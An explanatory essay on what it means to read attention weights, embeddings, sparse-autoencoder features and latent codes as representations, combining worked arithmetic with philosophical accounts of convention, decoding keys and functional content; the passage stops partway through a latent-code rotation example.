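# How people read attention maps, embeddings and latent codes as representations

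## What is being read, and what a reading claims

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many stages of arithmetic. Engineers design the arithmetic and the training procedure, and training sets the constants, often billions of them. Nobody specifies what the numbers computed between input and output should represent.

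People read those numbers anyway. Researchers shade the words of a sentence by how much "attention" each one received, plot words as dots on a plane, and write English labels for directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. They conclude from these displays that a model relied on a certain word or treats two meanings as alike.

A conclusion of this kind needs a justification. A driver is justified in reading a red octagon as "stop" by a convention, which is a regularity in using signs that holds because people expect it of each other. Another regularity, such as using a blue triangle, would have worked as well. A codebreaker needs a decoding key, a rule for inferring what a code stands for from its features. Perhaps a reader of neural networks needs neither, because what the network itself does with the numbers already fixes what they stand for.

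### The numbers and their displays

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, learned during training. Other networks assign embeddings to images, songs or customers. People usually display embeddings in a scatter plot, where software reduces each list to two coordinates and the viewer interprets nearby dots as similar things.

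From the table the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds at one layer and one position, while it processes an input, is an activation. The table holds a single embedding for "bank", but the activation at "bank" depends on the sentence, because the layers have by then mixed in material from the words around it. In the transformer, the design behind current chat assistants, each layer adds its output to whatever came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a plain sum:

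activation at layer ℓ = embedding + outputs of all attention modules and MLP blocks up to layer ℓ

An attention module moves material between positions. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") reworks each position on its own.

People rarely read raw activations directly. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that recovers a chosen property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Software can then colour each word of a text by the probe's score. A property is decodable if a newly trained probe can recover it, whether or not the network itself uses it.

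Another way in is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation *h* of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. The standard training objective penalises both the mismatch between *h* and its rebuilt version and the total size of the z's. The second penalty favours sums with few terms. Barez and colleagues say the standard dictionary for a model's middle layers has four to eight directions for each number in the activation. Some SAEs fix the number of active directions in advance, commonly between 32 and 150.

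Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a short description, called the feature label. The display shows the label above a list of these passages. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behavior regarding that concept. The advantage of the looser usage is that calling a direction a feature doesn't assume either property before someone has shown it.

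A latent code is the short vector into which a network compresses its input. In an autoencoder for photographs of faces, the first half of the network compresses each picture into a latent code, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from that code. Designers often add an on-screen slider that changes one number in the code. If the face begins to smile when a user drags the slider, someone labels the slider "smile".

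The remaining case is the attention weight, which people usually display as a heatmap. It deserves a worked example because its definition is exact and it is easy to read more into the weight than the definition supports.

### One attention calculation

Each attention module contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For example, one head in a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might process the phrase "terribly dull film". To update the position of "film", the head derives a query vector from that position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position, including "film". It then scores each position by taking the dot product of the query with that position's key and dividing by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The scores might be 2 for "dull", 1 for "terribly" and 0 for "film".

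A function called softmax turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

| Word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| terribly | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

The head then adds up the three value vectors in these proportions, applies one more linear step, and writes the result to the position of "film". The attention map for this head and this input is the table of all such rows, one for each position that receives an update. In the heatmap, "dull" has the darkest cell.

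The weight of 0.67 is by definition a mixing proportion. It doesn't establish the further claim that the model relied on the word "dull", as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the verdict on the review depends on a single coordinate of the mixture, and the value vectors hold 0.1 there for "dull", 3 for "terribly" and 0 for "film". Then "dull" contributes about 0.07 and "terribly" about 0.7, ten times as much, even though "terribly" has little more than a third of the weight of "dull".

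Attention weights also don't show how large the scores were. Three equal scores give each word a weight of one third, whether the scores are all 50 or all −50, so the weights add up to one even when nothing in the text is helpful. The weights here describe only one head in one layer. The model adds the outputs of other heads at the same position to the existing vector for "film", and in higher layers the vector at "dull" is already a mixture of what earlier layers added there.

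None of this rules out that the model relied on "dull", and it may well have. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) follows the dispute over attention as explanation from its start in 2019. The dispute is over whether a high attention weight means that the model relied on a word, not over the weight itself, which the softmax computes.

### Three claims that share a sentence

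The same gap opens for every other object on the list, and the word "representation" tends to cover it up. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes a thin sense of the word, common in machine learning, in which any internal state of a network is a representation. Someone who says that a code "represents X" usually means more than that, and could mean any of these:

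- The code carries information about X (the information claim).
- The network uses the code as information about X (the use claim).
- A person may take the code as a sign of X (the sign claim).

The information claim requires only statistical dependence, meaning that the code tends to vary when X varies. In this sense smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature, two stock examples that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects with the use of probes on language models. This standard is easy to meet. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences talk about representation, observes that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The standard is also unselective. A brain cell that fires at a bright patch beside a dark one carries information simultaneously about an edge in the image, the boundary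 between two objects, and a scrap of texture. Evidence that a code carries information about X therefore does not rule out that it also carries information about Y.

A code can also contain information that a reader cannot extract. Baker and colleagues compare the signals that leave the retina with an encrypted file. The signals contain the identity of the object in view, but only a recipient with the means to extract it can recover it. Whether a code is "readable" thus depends on who is reading and what tools they have. A probe is a tool that the researcher supplies, which is one reason *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats the meaning of a successful probe as an open question.

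For the use claim, the recipient has to be the network itself. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016). A temperature gauge sends current down a wire, and the heater runs while the current flows. Suppose the heater is rewired so that each burst of current toggles it between on and off. An engineer with a meter on the wire could record the same current in both systems, but in the rewired one its effect depends on whether the heater was already on. The engineer has to look at the heater to know what the current does as a signal. De-Wit and colleagues complain that brain imaging mostly studies what an experimenter can learn from a signal, when it should study what the rest of the brain can learn from it. Their complaint largely applies to networks too.

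The words "as information about X" require more than causal influence. Harding imagines BERT, a language model from 2018, tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires that the later layers use information about parts of speech in BERT's activations, and that this information misled them here. Finding the information with a probe is not enough. Harding therefore adds the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) grants that smoke indicates fire but denies that it represents fire in any meaningful way, because smoke cannot misrepresent fire.

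The sign claim is about people, and the "may" in it means that they have good grounds for taking something as a sign, not just that they do so. This claim can be true when the use claim is false. A forester can correctly read wet and dry years from a tree's rings, though the tree doesn't use the rings as a record of those years. The reverse is also possible, since a network might depend on a code that no person can interpret. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts inside networks that have no natural description in human terms.

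### Plausible readings, faithful readings and interventions

A reading can persuade people without being right about the network. The field's working terms for this come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). A reading is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. Faithfulness bears on the use claim, while plausibility bears on whether people take the code as a sign, not on whether they are justified in doing so. The paper's example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

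A reading can help people without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a tool that produces heatmaps over a text. When the model's answer is correct, the tool highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the first sort of map more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the maps don't show how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, since people who could see for themselves how the model worked would not need the reading.

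The same caution applies to readings in prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems that turn an activation into a written description, and gives the example of a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news. That description is highly plausible but could still be false. The paper requires that a check on such a description be able to show that it is false.

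Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any reading short enough to be useful leaves out part of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails. They would rather ask whether a reading is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that verdicts can therefore differ between tasks and models.

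Intervention is the proxy that comes closest to the use claim. Researchers change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the reading predicts. They may delete the state (ablation), replace it with the state from another input (patching), or push it along a chosen direction (steering). In the film review, an experimenter could remove "dull" from the mixture, which leaves "terribly" with 0.73 of the weight and "film" with 0.27, and see whether the verdict moves towards positive. The prediction has to be specific, because a change in the output shows only that the state matters somehow, and the state might carry something other than X. Baker and colleagues give the example of a well-known region of the frog's brain that drives the snap at passing prey. Decades after its discovery, researchers still argue over exactly what the activity there represents.

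The slider is the only one of the usual displays with a built-in intervention. The user changes a number in the latent code, and the decoder redraws the face. A heatmap, a scatter plot or a list of top examples shows numbers that the network produced, but not what effect they have later in the network.

The convention that darker cells mean larger weights is harmless because the people who draw heatmaps and the people who look at them share it, but it plays no part in how the network works. A trained probe or a catalogue of feature labels can serve as a decoding key, but researchers make both after the network has been trained. It is still unclear whether such a key can support the use claim or only the information claim, and whether someone who has one may treat the code as a sign while knowing nothing about what the network does with it.

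## Philosophical accounts: convention, decoding key and use

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. The vehicle might be ink on a map that stands for a street, or a direction in a model's activations that stands for the property of being a noun. People who study neural networks often use one word for both vehicle and content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from well-known papers in which "feature" refers first to an edge detector inside the network and then to an edge in the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend keeping the two apart, because finding the part of a network that carries a content doesn't explain why that part has that content.

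Philosophers asked what gives a vehicle its content long before neural networks existed. Some appeal to the people who use the sign, others to a decoding key, and others to the vehicle's job inside a larger system. A good way to compare these accounts is to ask whether they allow a reader to be wrong about what a code means, which is different from the code's message being false. A hiker who mistakes contour lines for footpaths has misread the map, but a hiker who reads the lines correctly can still get lost because of a bad survey. An account that rules out misreading can't justify one reading over another.

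### Conventions between senders and receivers

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis set out to explain how signs can get their meaning from convention when the parties have no language in which to agree on it. He modelled the problem as a game between a sender and a receiver. In one of his examples, Paul Revere learns from lanterns in a Boston church tower how the British troops are coming.

In the simplest version the troops come by land or by sea, with equal chances. The sexton of the church sees which it is and hangs one lantern or two. Revere sees only the lanterns, and warns the countryside of an attack by land or by sea. Both men score 1 if the warning fits the attack and 0 if it doesn't. Each has four possible plans, which give these average scores:

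| Sexton's plan | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always warn of land | Revere: always warn of sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the top left cell, every attack leads to the right warning, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of a land attack, they succeed only when the troops come by land, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Game theorists call this pooling, because the sexton sends the same signal in both states.

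Only two of the sixteen combinations score 1, and Lewis called these signalling systems. The game gives no reason to prefer either, since swapping "one" and "two" throughout turns each system into the other and leaves every score unchanged. But once the two men expect each other to follow one system, neither can gain by departing from it alone. The score would drop from 1 to ½ if Revere ignored the lanterns and to 0 if he read them the other way round. The choice between the systems is arbitrary, but a newcomer who reads the lanterns by the other system is mistaken, because the sexton does not use it.

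The players don't need to agree on a system, or even to understand that they are playing a game. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms discusses learners who only repeat what has worked. Suppose the sexton has an urn for each kind of attack, containing a ball for one lantern and a ball for two. Revere has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each warning. Each man draws a ball from the urn that matches what he sees, acts on it and puts it back. After a success, each man adds another ball of the kind he drew to that urn.

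Suppose the first success involves a land attack, one lantern and a land warning. Revere's urn for one lantern now contains two land balls and one sea ball. When the troops next come by sea, one lantern will lead to the right warning only a third of the time, while two lanterns will do so half the time, so the sexton is more likely to be rewarded for using two lanterns for the sea. A chance success in the first round has made both players more likely to settle on the same system, and further successes reinforce this. Skyrms and three co-authors proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states this process ends in a signalling system with probability one. With more states, or unequal chances, learners can get stuck in habits that convey only part of the information.

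A person looking at a heatmap isn't a player in such a game. Training adjusts a network according to a score for its outputs, and that score doesn't depend on how people read the attention weights. Training therefore doesn't push the weights towards values that people would read correctly.

Something closer to the game goes on inside the network. Earlier layers produce numbers, later layers respond to them, and training adjusts both to improve a single score. Whether a coordinate goes up or down for praise is as arbitrary as the number of lanterns, provided that the later layers respond accordingly. This isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because layers don't expect anything of each other. For an outsider the consequence is the same, though. Someone who sees only the coordinate has no way of telling which way round it works, and has to find out from what the rest of the network does with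 it. (Two networks that learn together can also settle on a code of their own.)

Conventions still govern how people read the display. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that people read every picture within a symbol system that determines which features of the marks count. He imagined a wiggly black line that could be either an electrocardiogram or part of a Hokusai drawing of Mount Fuji. The line's thickness and shade matter in the drawing, but only its course across the grid matters in the electrocardiogram.

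Goodman also distinguished what kind of picture something is from what it is a picture of. *The Turn of the Valve* (Frigg and Nguyen, 2017) builds on this distinction and illustrates it with two examples. In Dutch still lifes, a picture of a snail denotes humility, and Böcklin's *Isle of the Dead* shows an islet that doesn't exist. Similarly, a heatmap titled "What the model relied on" is a picture of reliance by its kind, but it may not depict any actual reliance.

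### Stipulation by users

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen went further in a 2006 paper, arguing that a thing represents whatever its users stipulate. A diner can make the salt shaker stand for Madagascar by saying so. On their view, resemblance makes some things more convenient to use than others, but it plays no part in making them representations. They leave the remaining question, how the diner's thoughts can be about Madagascar, to the philosophy of mind.

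Ruyant (2021), in *True Griceanism*, takes up two objections to this view. Liu observes that a stop sign or an airline's logo only has to bring something to mind, while a map or a scientific model has to let its user learn about its target. Nobody can learn the shape of Madagascar's coast from a salt shaker, even after stipulating that the shaker represents Madagascar. Boesch objects that individual scientists can't decide what a model represents, because that depends on how the model came about, what aims it served, and how a community received it.

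Ruyant replies that Callender and Cohen borrowed too little from Paul Grice, the philosopher of language who inspired them. Grice distinguished a natural sense of "mean", as when dark clouds mean rain, from the sense in which a person means something by a gesture. He connected the two with the example of a groan. An involuntary groan means that someone is in pain. Someone in pain may also groan openly and on purpose, so that others will recognise her intention and believe her because of it. An arbitrary sign can then replace the groan.

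Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning, what a speaker means on one occasion and the proper use of an expression in a community. Ruyant proposes the same distinction for models. On this account, models that teach people something can derive from plain symbols without being plain symbols themselves, and a model of the hydrogen atom can stand for a particular atom in one experiment without standing for that atom in general. This answers Boesch fairly well because it gives communal norms a separate role. Given Liu's point, a finished account must still explain how people learn from a vehicle whose link to its target began with a decision.

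On the bare stipulation view, people can't be wrong about the meaning of a code they stipulated. A researcher can settle what dark cells stand for by declaring that they stand for the words a model relied on, but this gives her no new evidence that the model relied on those words. Grice's fuller account allows misreading, because an audience can mistake a speaker's intention. But an activation has no speaker behind it and is more like an involuntary groan, which has natural meaning. If clouds naturally mean rain, it will rain. Similarly, a reader can be wrong in thinking that an activation naturally means X, but if it does, X is true and the activation can't be misrepresenting it.

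### Decoding keys: the DEKI account

Frigg and Nguyen want an account that explains how people learn from representations and still counts false ones as representations. In *Scientific Representation*, they imagine a shipbuilder who doesn't know the shape of a ship and uses an empty barrel as a model of it. The barrel turns out to be a poor model, but it is still a model of that ship.

Their account takes its name, DEKI, from denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, gives the definition in full. An interpreted object M represents a target T if and only if:

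1. M denotes T.
2. M exemplifies properties P₁, …, Pₙ.
3. A decoding key associates these with properties Q₁, …, Qₙ.
4. Someone imputes Q₁, …, Qₙ to T.

Litmus paper shows how the parts fit together. A chemist dips a strip into a beaker of vinegar, and it turns red. The strip denotes the liquid in that particular beaker. It is red, damp and five centimetres long, but of these properties it exemplifies only redness. An object exemplifies a property only if it has the property, the context makes the property relevant, and people can detect it. The decoding key translates red as acidic and blue as alkaline. The chemist then imputes acidity to the vinegar, even though the vinegar isn't red and the strip need not be acidic.

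A decoding key can be more subtle than a colour chart. Sartori's example uses a pair of equations that Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s for predators and prey, with Adriatic fish in mind. In the model, anything that kills members of both populations always raises the share of prey. Real fish populations don't follow the model exactly, so a careful user applies a decoding key that converts this result into a weaker claim, that fishing makes the share of prey more susceptible to rising.

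A reader who has a decoding key can still reach a false conclusion. Frigg and Nguyen distinguish between derivational correctness, which means reading the representation properly, and factual correctness, which means that the target has the properties the reader imputes to it. The chemist might confuse red with blue, or she might read the colour correctly from a contaminated strip. To establish factual correctness, she needs evidence beyond the strip, such as a different test of the vinegar.

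Decoding keys also differ in whether people choose them or discover them. A mapmaker who chooses a scale of 1:25,000 makes four centimetres stand for a kilometre, then draws the streets to fit. Litmus turns red in acid, and no one could have made red a reliable sign of alkalinity by choosing it. Chemists had to find out how the dye behaves by testing it in liquids whose acidity they could establish by other means.

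Frigg and Nguyen designed the account for scientific models, and this report applies it to an attention map. In the map for "terribly dull film", "dull" has the darkest cell.

What the map denotes is already ambiguous. It could be one head's mixing on this input or the whole model's reasoning about the review. People who look at the map often want to see the model's reasoning, although those who drew it usually have data only on the head's mixing. The columns are ambiguous too, because in higher layers the column headed "dull" no longer stands for that word alone.

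The map exemplifies the darkness of its cells. Their width and the font are irrelevant. More importantly, the map doesn't show the value vectors. Models normally leave out parts of a mechanism. Frigg and Nguyen's main example is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, which represents a national economy by water flowing through tanks and pipes. The machine can't run without its pump, but users ignore the pump because it corresponds to nothing in the economy. An attention map differs because the missing value vectors bear directly on what readers want to know.

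The decoding key then has two stages. In the first, darkness stands for the size of the attention weight, by the convention of the display. In the second, the weight stands for how much the model relies on a word, which needs to be justified. A larger weight does not mean a larger contribution when the value vectors reverse the order, as in the case where "terribly" contributed ten times as much as "dull" despite its smaller weight.

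A weaker decoding key, in the spirit of the one for the fish, does hold. The head's mixture is

0.67 × value of "dull" + 0.24 × value of "terribly" + 0.09 × value of "film"

so a small change in the value vector of "dull", with the weights held fixed, changes the mixture by 0.67 of that amount. The weight is therefore an exact measure of how sensitive the mixture is to each value vector. That is a true and sometimes useful claim about one head. It is much less than the claim that the model judged the film by the word "dull", and replacing the word in the text would normally change the weights as well.

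The last step, imputation, is easy to overlook because the reader simply concludes that the model relied on "dull". On the DEKI account, this conclusion may be a correct reading of the map under the reader's decoding key and still be false of the model. Readers can therefore be wrong about the model even when they haven't misread the map. The account is less helpful when two readers use different decoding keys, since each reads correctly by her own. For litmus, laboratory practice and a long record of tests establish which key to use. Attention weights were not designed to fit a decoding key, as a mapmaker's map is, and a record of tests has to come from experiments on the model.

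The comparison with litmus also shows when a reader doesn't need to know the mechanism. A chemist can use litmus without knowing how the dye works, and someone with a well-tested probe for nouns can use activations as a sign that a word is a noun without knowing what the network does with them. She can check the probe's results independently against a list of nouns. But if she claims that the network relies on the code, only evidence about how the network uses it can check her claim.

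### Can an account do without denotation?

Inferentialists object to DEKI's starting point. They start with the inferences that people draw from a model to its target, and think that representation consists only of these inferences. In 2022, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord proposed a strict version, in which a model is a scientific representation of a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They wanted to avoid relying on denotation, similarity or shared structure. Critics had accused earlier inferentialists of relying on one of these relations without admitting it.

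Khalifa and his co-authors list the conditions that entitle a scientist to draw an inference from a model, rather than appealing to a basic relation. There must be a plausible interpretation of the model's parts, and the conclusion must follow from the model's assumptions. The other conditions concern measurement, the absence of defeaters, and relevance. The list suits attention maps rather well because it focuses on the problematic step, which is inferring from an input's attention weight that the model relies on that input.

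Sartori replies that the definition itself relies on denotation, because the inferences in question start from one system and end in claims about another. Unless something has already established that the equations are about the Adriatic fish and not some other population, a scientist who derives results from them has not inferred anything about those fish. Sartori adds that DEKI never offered denotation as a sufficient justification for such inferences, so part of the dispute rests on a misunderstanding.

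Sartori seems right that we have to settle what a representation denotes before we can judge inferences from it. With an attention map, for example, one can't say whether an inference is justified without first settling whether the map is about one head or the whole model. But denotation is easy to establish, and establishing it doesn't help a reader know whether the inference holds. The two sides also describe failure differently, though the reader can be wrong on either view. If no inference from weights to reliance is justified, then on the strict inferentialist view the map doesn't represent reliance at all, while on the DEKI view it may represent reliance falsely.

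### Content without an outside reader

The accounts so far all require a person to interpret the vehicle. But if a frog's brain has content, it had that content before anyone studied it. The remaining accounts locate content in the system that contains the vehicle.

Fields differ over how much a system must use a state for that state to count as a representation. Baker and colleagues sort research into three levels. At the first, carrying information is enough. At the second, the information must be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the state. A neuroscientist who shows that a simple linear classifier can recover an object's identity from brain activity is working at the second level. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to classify the assumptions behind five machine-learning papers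 and found that three treated representations as constructions rather than discoveries, though five papers and a single coder are too few to support a claim about the field.

An account of representation based only on information cannot explain misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. She reaches left for a cup on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But the state of her visual system depends on the cup's position as reliably as anyone else's does, so it carries just as much information about that position.

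Jerry Fodor made the difficulty precise. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. If the state means whatever reliably causes it, then it means "dog or horse in poor light", and the horse can't count as causing an error. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the dog causes the state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and correlation gives no reason to pick the dog over either of these as what the state means.

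In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that a representation has the function of indicating something. A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes. When an engineer builds it into a thermostat because its bending indicates temperature, the strip acquires the function of indicating temperature. If someone then holds a match beside it, the strip misrepresents the temperature of the room. Learning can give an animal's internal state a function in the same way, by giving the state control over movement because of what it indicates.

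Ruth Millikan looked instead at the consumer, the part of the system that responds to the sign. A much-discussed example is a bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull it towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. An experimenter can lure it to the surface with a bar magnet. If the function of the magnets is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they do so perfectly even then. On Millikan's account, the sign means that there is oxygen-free water in the direction of the pull, because that had to be true for the swimming mechanism to succeed in the past, and so the sign is false near the bar magnet.

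This difference affects which labels are correct for parts of a network. Suppose a coordinate in the review classifier rises whenever a text contains "1/10", and that in the training data only hostile reviewers wrote this. A favorable new review reads "anyone who gives this 1/10 is a fool". The coordinate rises and the model returns "negative". If the coordinate's function is to indicate the string, it worked correctly and the error occurred in the later layers. If its content depends on what must be true for those layers to classify correctly, it falsely represented the reviewer as hostile. The label "hostile reviewer" is therefore right on the second view and wrong on the first, even though every number in the network is the same on both.

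Function usually comes from history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate's brain works like the man's, but it has no past, so on an evolutionary account its states mean nothing. The same problem arises for language models, which didn't evolve either. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), accepts that the duplicate would start with no settled content but argues that it would gain some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

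Shea's central notion is the task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly across varied conditions and that a process such as selection or learning has stabilised. On his account, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about that property and this helps explain how the system performs the task function. Shea also thinks states can represent through structural correspondence, as when the distances on a map match those between streets.

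Training looks like exactly the kind of process Shea has in mind, and its objective is documented, unlike that of evolution. But Harding notes that a current language model first learns to predict text and is then tuned with different objectives, and that people also ask it to perform tasks it wasn't trained for, using only examples in the prompt. It isn't obvious which of these stages determines the functions, or whether learning from a prompt stabilises anything.

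Landau and Keren argue that structure without function doesn't determine content, and they apply this argument to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). The hypothesis holds that large models trained on different data converge on the structure of a single reality. The evidence is that different models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Landau and Keren reply that two systems may arrange their inputs in the same way without anything determining what the arrangement is about. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues (2026), in which many of the alignment effects disappeared after a correction for chance agreement.

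### Harding's tests for neural networks

Harding makes the idea of content through use testable. Her three criteria are that an internal state carries information about a property, that the model uses this information in a task, and that the state can misrepresent the property.

Harding starts from the idea that a message is informative only relative to a decoding scheme. Revere learns something from one lantern only because two would have meant something else. For activations, the relevant scheme is that of the later layers. Researchers know every multiplication these layers perform, but the layers never output an explicit label such as "noun" that anyone could look up. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers could plausibly extract the property. The probe should be linear where the evidence suggests that the layers extract the property linearly, and it should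 be no bigger than necessary.

The information criterion uses a standard measure. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average error, measured in bits on new inputs, can't on average be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a noun is singular or plural with equal chances, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits then guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

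To test for use, a researcher changes the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the network used the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives the example of a model continuing "the man with the children". Before the change, the model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about number moves both to 50 per cent, this is evidence that the model used it. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output may be worse, but the verb has changed in tense, not number, so the result is not evidence that the model used information about number.

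To test for misrepresentation, the researcher makes the opposite change, altering the activation for the sentence about dancing waltzes so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT had represented the word as a verb, it should now be more likely to accept the sentence. If it isn't, the explanation fails for that activation.

These tests are ideals, since nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats the evidence as a matter of degree. Under her tests, a reader can still clearly be wrong, because someone who says that an activation represents number is predicting what the network will do, and that prediction may be false.

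Others doubt the third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which covers when a model's internal states deserve to be called beliefs, treats a separate condition on misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects it in a general account of representation. Yetman's four conditions are that a state carries information about something, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state plays a causal role in this behaviour. The system must exploit the state for its content, so using a map of Toronto to mop up milk would not count.

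Yetman argues that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain success and failure. A driver with an accurate map will reliably go wrong if he holds it upside down, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. Both examples are convincing, but they do little to weaken Harding's account, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. A map with the wrong side streets meets that requirement, and Harding grants that a false representation will not always harm performance. The examples do show that a researcher can't infer from a correct output that the representation behind it was accurate.

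Yetman's other complaint is stronger. On Harding's account, whether a model represents something is relative to a task, so a model might represent grammatical number only for choosing verbs. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get between any two points in the city, and attributing the map to her is useful because it explains all these trips at once. A reader who finds that a network uses a code in one task and then gives the code a general label is also making a claim about many tasks, with evidence from only one.

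Fodor's problem also arises at the end of Harding's procedure. If two properties always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change an activation's information about one without changing its information about the other. Harding allows that in some such cases it is indeterminate which of the two the activations represent. The coordinate that rose for "1/10" might be such a case as long as only hostile reviewers write "1/10". A researcher who labels the coordinate "hostile reviewer" would then be choosing one reading when the network's use of the code does not determine which is correct.

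## Mathematical results: how many readings fit the same code

The coordinate that rises for "1/10" had two readings, but in other settings a code has infinitely many that fit equally well. This usually happens because a reader may map the system's states to their supposed meanings in any way at all, so almost any meaning will fit.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. One such program takes no input and alternates between two states, A and B. A rock that lies in a field for four seconds passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, which all differ slightly because the rock's surroundings keep changing. If A stands for "r₁ or r₃" and B for "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. A different grouping of the same four states would match a program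 that goes through A, A, B, C.

In 1992 John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He thought some of its molecules must be moving in a pattern with the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. Philosophers call these triviality arguments. If they succeed, we learn nothing about a system from a report that it carries out a computation.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, while a program also specifies what the machine would have done from other states. If the alternating machine had started in B, it would have gone to A next, but Putnam's grouping gives no reason to expect the rock to do anything comparable. Chalmers saw that requiring the right behavior from other states is still too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial meets that requirement for every program without inputs. Each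 setting of the dial starts a separate sequence of states that someone can group to match the program. He also required that the program's states have parts, that each part correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the object's parts affect each other as the program specifies. A wall is very unlikely to meet that condition for a word processor.

### Rotating a latent code

Latent codes allow a similar freedom, and a little geometry is enough to show it. Imagine a generative model that draws pictures of discs from a code of two numbers. The number z₁ controls the size of the disc and z₂ its brightness. The model picks each number independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero, and a decoder *g* turns the pair into a picture. The probability density of a code is

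p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so rotating all the codes about the origin leaves their distribution unchanged. Now rotate every code by 45 degrees, and build a new decoder that undoes the rotation before it draws. If R is the rotation, then

z′ = Rz and g′(z′) = g(R⁻¹z′)

The sine and cosine of 45 degrees are both about 0.71, which gives these codes:

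| Picture | Code in the original model | Code in the rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average disc | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| One unit larger | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| One unit brighter | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Larger and brighter | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

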